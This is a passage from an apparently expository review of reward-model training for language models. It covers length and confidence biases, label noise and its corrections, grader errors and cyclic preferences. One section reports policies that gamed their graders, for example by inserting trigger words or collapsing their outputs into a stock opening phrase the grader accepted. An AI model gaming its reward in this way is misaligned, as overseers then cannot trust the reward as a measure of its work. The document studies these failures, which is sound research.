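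The reward model in these experiments had 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted about 2% of them. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results and an almost identical ranking of the groups of features. The larger model memorized slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The researchers acknowledge that results at these sizes are weak evidence about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

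### Correlations, edits and retraining

These results are associations. As with the word counter in the first section, ordinary training can't always distinguish between length causing a preference and length merely accompanying it. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, states this limit as a formal proposition.

A correlation in the data also doesn't establish that a trained model uses the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this on text classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" was associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). To see whether a classifier relied on such a cue, they had a language model remove it while preserving the meaning, and measured how the prediction changed. Of the ten cues tested, the BERT classifier relied on nine, and the RoBERTa classifier, trained on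 the same data, relied on six.

An edit of this kind shows that a feature affects a particular model's output, but it is harder to be sure that the edit changed nothing else. Lengthening a response may add padding or useful detail, and a reward model should respond to useful detail. Researchers therefore need a separate check on quality, either a known answer or people's judgments of the original and edited versions.

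Retraining a reward model helps researchers find out where its reliance on a feature came from. If they change the training pairs and the feature's effect disappears, the original pairs probably contributed to it. But the new dataset usually differs from the original in more than one way, so it can be hard to tell which difference removed the effect.

### Length

In the best-known early audit, *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgments of long answers; Stack, where upvotes on a technical forum decide the winner; and RLCD, where a language model deliberately wrote better and worse replies. They measured the correlation between length and score across eight responses to the same prompt. Then they discarded pairs until the chosen response was longer than the rejected one exactly as often as it was shorter,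 and by the same amounts, and retrained the models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

Raters only mildly preferred longer responses, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. The models learned little from most training pairs. The pairs they predicted correctly with confidence were overwhelmingly ones where the longer response won, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where it lost. On WebGPT, balancing the training data by length removed the correlation and left accuracy close to chance, so the reward model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation survived balancing, so the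 length imbalance in the data can't have been its only source.

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding responses only for how close they came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred these policies' responses to the starting model's in 56% to 64% of cases, compared with 58% to 63% for policies trained on learned rewards. The judges may themselves favor long responses, but Singhal and colleagues point out that longer responses were often more informative, which is a legitimate reason for people to prefer them. These experiments don't separate the two explanations.

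Mathematics problems can separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness, because padding can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of grade-school problems, with both kinds averaging under 200 words. A language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

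All five reward models they examined failed this test, in different directions. The oldest, a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length but often picked the correct one once it was padded. Padding made several newer models, including the leader on the public benchmark RewardBench 2, more likely to choose the wrong solution. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses. Fein and colleagues suggest that this curation went too far, which is plausible, but they did not test the explanation by retraining the models without it.

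The benchmark leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalizes padding in the edited solutions, but its scores have a correlation of 0.27 with length across the responses in RewardBench 2. Both results can be right if the better responses in the benchmark also tend to be longer. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the model favors long responses.

The overall correlation between response length and score has probably weakened since 2023. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of several hundred general prompts. Within a prompt, the correlation had an average absolute value of 0.10 across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the earlier study. The prompts and models differ, so the comparison is rough.

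Fein and colleagues also edited the reward models themselves. They averaged a model's internal representation h over padded solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then removed it before the model computed its score:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the representation's entire component along p. On mathematics problems, this cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007. The top-scored of 64 solutions was then correct 62.8% of the time instead of 62.1%, so the length bias it removed had reduced these models' accuracy only slightly when they picked from ordinary solutions.

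### Lists, jargon and vague answers

Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so researchers must use human judgment to evaluate edited responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites separates the effect of the feature from the general effect of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

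The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, but on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting. The models chose the list in 89.5% of those pairs, but people mostly preferred the list too, so this rate alone doesn't show a strong bias. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

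Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. In a sample of the training data, when only one response in a pair used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. When only one used lists, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The small advantage for jargon is consistent with the results of Singhal and colleagues, where a mild imbalance in the data accompanied a strong effect on the scores.

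Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra pairs, in which the original chosen response beat a rejected one rewritten to contain the feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Moya and colleagues' proposed remedy, ties with random labels, pushes the weight on a feature towards zero. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' extra pairs, the response rewritten to contain the feature always loses, so these pairs can push the weight below zero even where people reasonably like the feature.

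Human choices aren't always a good standard for judging agreement with the user, because people picked the flattering version about as often as the reward models did. Fein and colleagues instead used factual questions, keeping only those on which a reward model scored the right answer highest. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single internal direction did not fix this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

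### Confidence

Human ratings are a particularly doubtful standard for confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously, and had separate groups of people rate the assertiveness and the quality of each response. The two ratings correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues leave open whether sounding assertive raised the quality ratings, since good responses may simply sound more assertive.

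Their evidence on factual errors is stronger. Another group of raters marked errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The raters missed more errors in assertive responses. They also reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own labels aren't neutral, but if they are roughly right, a reward model that fits the raters' choices will learn to overvalue assertiveness.

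In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took chosen and rejected responses from a benchmark and added a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to each. They then tested how reward models scored the same response with high confidence (7 to 10) and with low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, for both chosen and rejected responses.

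High confidence can be appropriate, so favoring it on good responses is no fault. The problem is that the preference didn't reverse on bad ones. To correct this, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term is small when high confidence raises the score of a chosen response, and the second is small when high confidence lowers the score of a rejected one. After this training, the reward model favored low confidence on rejected responses. The method needs no correct answers because it treats chosen responses as correct, but this assumption can be wrong. In the earlier example about the moons of Mars, the wrong answer "three" is chosen over "twelve", so training would lead the reward model to favor a confident "three".

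Fein and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, using questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and argued that a capable reward model should rank the four combinations in this order:

correct > correct but hedged > wrong but hedged > wrong

A small penalty for hedging a correct answer is acceptable because a direct answer is more useful, but the measured penalty was too large. When the correct answer included a hedge, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one.

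In another test, each answer carried a label of low, medium or high confidence. The researchers recorded which label gave the correct answer its highest score from a reward model, and whether the model had ranked that answer first without a label. If the model's preference for confidence reflected its ability to tell right from wrong, the two should be correlated. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model, 0.18 for another recent one, and practically zero for the DeBERTa model.

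These figures suggest that a preference for confidence reflects both useful information and bias, in proportions that vary between models. Removing the internal directions for the confidence labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, as would be expected if a blanket preference for high confidence had been hiding useful information. In the best model, the same removal at full strength discarded information, lowering the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength made almost no difference.

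Removing the direction for hedging had a more consistent effect. Every model then favored direct answers on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where it had not. Nobody can run this check on open-ended questions, because it requires knowing which answers deserved confidence.

### Which model wrote the response

Which language model wrote a response can also be a genuine sign of quality, because some models are better than others. In PRISM, the reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, with a rank correlation above 0.8. But Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models did worse on pairs where a generally weaker model wrote the preferred response. Performance dropped moderately if the pair had been in training and substantially if it hadn't. A reward model trained on pairs labelled by model size would have the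 same weakness.

The reward models also performed worse when the same language model had written both responses, especially on training pairs. This could be because they relied on which model wrote each response, but two responses from one model may also be closer in quality and harder to rank.

Fein and colleagues tested whether newer reward models prefer particular writing styles. For each of ten language models, they took the probability the model assigned to a response, adjusted for length, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the response is unusually typical of that model. Across 4,800 responses, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variance in the ranking.

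This evidence is weaker than the evidence on length and confidence. A style could correlate with reward because the models that write that way give better answers. Neither study edited responses to help separate style from quality, for example by rewriting a response in another model's style and having people confirm that the content was equally good.

### Removing the question

A more drastic edit is to delete the question and score the response alone. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reward models for mathematics. These models learned from correctness labels instead of comparisons, so the results may not fully apply to the reward models described so far. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of kept solutions with correct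 answers, averaged over four benchmarks. One of the two Llama models learned from labels on whole solutions, and the other from labels on individual steps.

| Reward model (solutions per problem) | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters (16) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama, whole solutions (8) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
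| Llama, individual steps (8) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

When the question was removed, selecting solutions with the reward models still brought 70% to 80% of the original improvement. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score whether a solution is coherent and don't check that it follows from the problem.

The other columns support a milder reading. The Llama models lost the whole benefit of selection when they were shown the question from a different problem, so they do use the question when they have one. Changing the numbers in a question also altered the Skywork model's scores considerably, as it should, since the solution no longer fit. A written solution usually repeats the quantities in the problem, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. But without the question, a reward model can't detect when a careful solution is based on a misreading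 of the problem.

Training on comparisons does even less to make a reward model use the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so any feature that generally separates good responses from bad ones will lower the loss, whether or not it relates to the prompt. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt is labeled as better than a chosen response to a different prompt. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed the same or rose by up to 2.6 percentage points, and the correlation between length and score fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. The models may have relied less on length because they learned to use relevance. But chosen responses were longer on average, so the preferred response in the added pairs tended to be the shorter one, which alone could have lowered the correlation.

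## Random and systematic labelling errors

Some of what the audits found may come from wrong labels. Annotators get tired, misread a response or overlook its mistakes. Research on noisy labels shows that a model can often learn the right pattern even when many of its labels are wrong, but this depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Errors are random if they are equally likely whatever the features of the pair, and systematic if some feature, such as length, makes them more likely.

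### How random errors change a preference

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and accidents such as mis-clicks then flip a share e of the labels. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and no flip occurred, or preferred B and a flip did occur. The chance of a label for A is therefore

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.2, p′ is 0.62. Subtracting one half from each side gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Random flips therefore shrink the majority's lead but don't reverse it as long as e is below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it they favour the wrong response.

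Randomly flipped labels can make it impossible for a single set of scores to fit every pair exactly. Take three responses with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins 73.1% of the time in each adjacent pair and 88.1% of the time in the outer pair. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers these rates to 63.9% and 72.9%. The log-odds, which should equal the score gaps, are now 0.57 for each adjacent pair and 0.99 for the outer pair. The two adjacent gaps add up to 1.14, not 0.99, so no set of scores fits all three pairs exactly. If the pairs are equally common, the best fit places adjacent scores 0.52 apart. This preserves the order but shrinks the gaps to about half their true size, which affects a policy in training much as doubling the KL penalty would.

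The misfit arises because flips limit how large a lead can appear. With 20% of labels flipped, even a response that everyone prefers wins only 80% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.39. If annotators compare only some of the pairs, this limit can reverse the ranking. Suppose A, B, C and D have true scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. After the flips, A appears to lead D by 1.36. B appears to lead C by 0.987, and C appears to lead D by the same amount, so B appears to lead D by 1.97 and ranks above A. A reward model is less exposed to this problem than a table of separate scores because it scores responses using shared features.

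### When the errors depend on length

Now suppose raters make mistakes only when the better answer is shorter, and they mislabel 60% of those pairs (e = 0.6). Within this group, a 70% majority for the better answer becomes a 46% minority.

The overall error rate can still look modest. Suppose the better answer is shorter in 30% of pairs, and raters mislabel 60% of those pairs and no others. Then 18% of all labels are wrong, fewer than in the random example. A scorer that always picks the longer answer matches 88% of the labels, while a perfect judge of quality matches only 82%. A developer who tested both on new pairs from the same raters would choose the length scorer, even though it picks the better answer in only 70% of pairs.

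When a systematic error affects more than half of the labels in a group, adding raters and taking a majority vote, the usual remedy for noisy labels, makes the result worse. If 11 raters independently label a pair whose better answer is shorter, the majority is right 25% of the time. With 101 raters, it is right 2% of the time. If errors were instead random, at a rate of 20%, a majority of 11 raters would be right 99% of the time.

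### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Neural networks can learn to classify images even when most of their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognized over 90% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. Networks also tolerated false labels that favoured particular digits, as long as the correct label remained the most common one. The noise in these experiments could depend on which digit an image showed but not on anything else about the image, so the experiments didn't test errors such as raters misreading only slanted sevens.

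Tolerating this much noise takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the training sets had about 22,000 and 510,000 images.

If the error rate is known, developers can also correct the loss. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, constructed a loss whose average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels. For comparisons with a single flip rate e, it is

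[(1 − e) × (loss with the label as given) − e × (loss with the label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

In the Mars example, the loss was 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. With e = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If A is the true choice, 80% of labels will favour A and 20% B, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the original loss for A.

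Natarajan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, minimizing the corrected loss produces a predictor close to the best available one for clean labels. With little data, the method can still fail. On a medical dataset of 270 cases, its accuracy was 83% with 20% of labels flipped but 57% with 40% flipped, about the same as the 56% from always guessing the more common class. The proof allows different error rates for the two classes, which in comparison data could describe raters who favour whichever response appears first. Natarajan and colleagues left errors that depend on the individual example to future work.

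Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the same correction to DPO and to reward models. By their analysis, random flips multiply the number of comparisons needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. This factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. The digit experiments fit a similar inverse-square rule. When the share of clean labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, the training set needed grew 23-fold, close to the predicted increase of about 21-fold.

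Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 comparisons. They also tried an older "conservative" loss, which averages the losses for the given and reversed labels with weights 1 − e and e. The table shows the average true reward of the reviews.

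| Method | Clean labels | 40% flipped | Flipped, conservative loss | Flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The conservative loss in effect applies the flips a second time. In the example where flips turned 70% into 62%, it would train the model to predict 57%, while the corrected loss would restore 70%. This explains why the conservative loss didn't help DPO, but not why it helped the reward model. The corrected loss requires the flip rate, which the researchers knew because they had flipped the labels themselves. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning an unknown rate by cross-validation.

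### Experiments that corrupt preference labels

Sun and colleagues tested reward models at six noise levels. Another reward model acted as the annotator and picked the better response with probability σ(β × true score gap). As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the share of the 40,000 labels that were wrong fell from 38% to 5%. The researchers used each trained reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. Bradley–Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the performance of classifiers trained on one response at a time fell less as errors increased.

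These errors were easy for the Bradley–Terry model to fit, because the formula σ(β × gap) is itself a Bradley–Terry model with every score multiplied by β. The noise therefore shrinks the scores without causing a misfit like the 1.14 and 0.99 above. As in the proof, length and tone influenced the errors only through the true score.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, instead corrupted the labels of a real dataset, HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of them at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved with 16% of labels swapped in a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% swapped in one with 2 billion. The flipping formula predicts halving at 25% for small gaps and somewhat earlier for large ones, so both results are in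 the expected region. A developer who monitors only accuracy could miss a large change in the size of the scores.

Wu also introduced systematic errors by reversing every label in a chosen 30% of the pairs. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the pairs with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because wrong labels on clear cases would seem to mislead the model more. If the result holds for other datasets, it is a problem, since annotators are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

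As the noise increased, the scores also became more correlated with response length. The correlation was 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels and 0.39 for the model trained with half of the labels swapped. With half of them swapped, the labels favour neither long nor short responses, so the correlation with length must come from the network or the training process. When Wu used the model trained on these labels to choose among up to 64 responses, a model trained on the original labels gave its choices no higher scores than random picks. The first model's own top score still rose with the number of candidates, but this happens with any scorer, because the highest of 64 random numbers tends to exceed the highest of four.

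Other studies make the chance of a label flip depend on features of the data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's accuracy fell quickly as such flips increased. Its method estimates both the preferences and the chance that each pair's label was flipped, and the estimated chances closely matched the simulated ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests both random flips and flips that favour shorter responses, again measuring accuracy on a test set.

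Estimating flips this way requires assumptions about what causes them. If the shorter answer wins 46% of the time, the true preference for it could be 70% with 60% of the labels flipped, or 46% with no flips. Both cases produce the same win rate, so collecting more of these labels cannot distinguish them. Someone has to supply better labels for some pairs or decide in advance which features should not matter.

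Automatic filters for bad labels run into the same difficulty. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, and finds many of them in public preference datasets, whoever or whatever annotated the data. The paper argues that noise in such data typically depends on the example, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, and calls learning from it an open challenge. In the example where raters mislabel 60% of the pairs whose better answer is shorter, a trained model may learn to favour length. A filter like Cleanlab would then flag the 12% of labels that favour the shorter response, although all of them are correct.

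### Errors by graders in reinforcement learning

Graders that reward a policy directly also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a correct reference usually exists. If a grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, its average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

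J = 1 − a − b

When both rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor as in the flipping formula. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.90. A language-model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.50.

A theoretical analysis covered by the review predicts that, under random errors, a policy improves when J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the benchmark. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But the amount of noise that can be tolerated varies, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

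Qwen models may also make noise look less harmful than it is. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on the same benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first part of their text. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

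Systematic errors are far more damaging when a policy can learn to trigger them. In one set of arithmetic tasks, the policy answered 85.6% of problems correctly when trained with an accurate grader. When the grader also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time caused no such drop, because using it earned too little reward. The same thing has happened without planted errors, when a language-model grader tended to accept stock openings and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

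A systematic error does less damage if the policy can't exploit it. Incomplete tests for programming problems raised the reward in training by 8.4 percentage points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. Accuracy falls gradually as the number of wrong answer keys increases. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. A comparison between studies supports this, though their set-ups differ. Training with judges that were 81% accurate or worse made a policy worse than it was at the start, while Qwen2.5-7B improved greatly with 40% of its rewards reversed at random.

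### Outside the training distribution

Guarantees like that of Natarajan and colleagues limit the average error, measured against clean labels, on the same kinds of examples as in training. A reward model that orders 99% of such pairs correctly could still be wrong about every pair of a kind that makes up 1% of them. The guarantees set no limit on error for kinds of response that never appear in training.

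A systematic labelling error can leave the majority label correct for every training pair and still cause a reward model to misrank other pairs. Suppose one response in each training pair is one unit better and either one unit longer or one unit shorter. The true score gap is 1, regardless of length. Raters flip no labels when the better response is longer, but flip 30% when it is shorter. The better response then wins 73% of the first group and 59% of the second, with log-odds of 1 and 0.37. A score with weights of 0.69 on quality and 0.31 on length fits both groups exactly and ranks every training pair correctly. But it puts a response that is one unit better and three units shorter than its rival 0.25 behind. Flipping 20% of all labels at random would instead give weights of 0.57 on quality and 0 on length, which keep the right order at any length.

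The guarantee from Chowdhury and colleagues also covers the true reward of the trained policy, whose responses can differ from those in the comparisons, but it requires stronger assumptions. For simple policies whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of known features, the starting model's responses must vary in every direction that those features can take. The bound gets worse the more the trained policy's responses vary compared with the starting model's. The label flips must also be random, so the bound does not cover raters who favour longer responses.

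Experiments only partly show how labelling errors affect generalization outside the training distribution. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) made an irrelevant feature, such as a date, mark the correct answer in 10% or 90% of the training examples, then tested the models on a wider range of tasks. Going from 10% to 90% sharply lowered accuracy in one document-reading task, where the marked examples all had "no answer" as the correct response. In mathematics, models trained with DPO changed little. These results don't show how rater errors affect reward models, because the labels were correct and the researchers measured language models' answers rather than reward models' rankings.

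Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct measurement from a study of grader errors, which included rejecting correct answers because of their format. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained in mathematics on these rewards, the noise damaged its ability to answer science questions, which the training wasn't meant to change. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of such questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

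None of these studies trains a reward model on systematically wrong comparisons and then tests it on responses better than any it was trained on. One obstacle is deciding what counts as correct in such a test. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) trains language models on preference data with some labels switched and scores their responses with a reward model, but warns that these scores are only a proxy for quality, particularly for unfamiliar responses.

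Error rates can also change with the problems and responses being graded, so a correction tuned on familiar responses may use the wrong rate on new ones. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

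## Cyclic preferences and what a single score does with them

Most of the examples so far assumed that every response has a true value and that labels are imperfect measurements of it. But raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, and then their combined preferences may not match any set of scores.

### A majority that runs in a circle

Suppose three raters rank the same three responses from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, named after the French philosopher who described it in 1785 while studying elections.

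When every pair is equally common in the training set, a Bradley–Terry model trained on these raters' labels ranks responses by their average share of wins. That share is 50% for each response here, so all three get the same score. The model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one, and more labels from the same raters would not change this. If the training set contains twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the model scores A 0.27 above B, with C halfway between them, even though the raters' preferences have not changed.

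Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is tied, scores can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The size of the gap between scores doesn't matter. A cycle rules out such scores because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Without a cycle, some response must beat all the others. If every response lost to another, moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it would eventually lead back to an earlier response, which would complete a cycle. The unbeaten response gets the top score, and the same argument then finds the next one among the remaining responses.

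The theorem shows that suitable scores exist, but training may not find them. The earlier example with majorities of 55%, 55% and 90% had no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry fit still reversed one majority.

How often cycles arise depends on how much the raters' rankings have in common. If three raters rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues get about 6% when they draw the population shares of the six possible rankings at random. More responses mean more trios, so the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, which already gives three random raters at least a 43% chance of a cycle. The chance still approaches 100% when raters tend to favour the same responses, if the differences in the responses' appeal stay within fixed limits, because adding responses then makes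 many of them nearly equal.

One cycle among many responses may do little harm. In an example from the same paper, three responses form a cycle, and a fourth is preferred to each of them 51% to 53% of the time. If all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the fourth response first, so a developer who wants only the best response gets the right one.

### Inconsistent people or changing rankings

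In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky tested whether one person's preferences can run in a circle. He offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some people chose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, whose odds looked about the same, but chose the better odds when they compared gambles from opposite ends of the series. Tversky explained these cycles by proposing that people ignored small differences in the odds.

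Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that much apparent intransitivity is noise. Experimenters ask a person about the same pair many times, and the person's ranking may change between occasions. Someone who held each of the three rankings above a third of the time would produce the same cycle as the three raters, even though their preferences were transitive at every moment.

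But changing rankings can't explain every cycle. At most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true under a single ranking, so the three choice rates can't add up to more than 200%, however often the ranking changes. The three raters reach this limit exactly. Rates of 75% on all three pairs would add up to 225%, which would be evidence that the person really chooses in a circle.

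Pooled labels can cause problems for a reward model in either case. Fitting separate scores to groups of raters with different tastes can remove cycles that come from disagreement between the groups, but it would not help with raters who follow a rule like the one Tversky described.

### Cycles in language-model judges

Many labels now come from language models, which can repeat a comparison as often as researchers like. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models judge responses to a varied set of instructions. For each instruction, they took responses from three language models, had each judge compare every pair in both orders, and averaged the results. The table shows how often the judges' preferences were intransitive.

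| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, the others similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| One clearly worst, the others similar | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Judging three pairs by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was close to guessing. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the responses apart and relied on biases instead. They found that one such bias, a preference for the response in a particular position, was a major cause of intransitivity but not the only one.

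Averaging the stronger judge's preferences over all instructions removed the cycles, but the ranking of 20 models still depended on which model served as the baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%. A single score can therefore summarize slightly cyclic preferences well.

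*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2% in a set of labels from GPT-4o, and more intransitivity in the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the judges to reason step by step before comparing two responses made them more accurate but more intransitive. Fewer cycles therefore don't guarantee better judgments. For example, the word counter from the first section never produces a cycle, because it ranks every response by length.

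Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They varied the wording, order and labels, and tested whether any random-utility model could explain the choices. They define a random-utility model as one in which each item has one fixed score, the chooser adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and the item with the higher total wins. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both fit this definition.

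Every model in the family satisfies a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. Random label flips preserve this condition because they pull all win rates towards 50% without changing their order. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of the condition on average, and compared this with simulated choices that satisfied it. The shortfall was too large to be sampling noise for nearly every combination of model and task, and it remained significant when they fixed the wording and order. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

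Choices can fail this test without forming a cycle. For example, they fail if A beats C only 55% of the time, while one of the other two majorities (A over B and B over C) is 55% and the other is 90%. The rejection also doesn't cover choosers whose whole ranking changes between occasions, which many economists would call random utility too.

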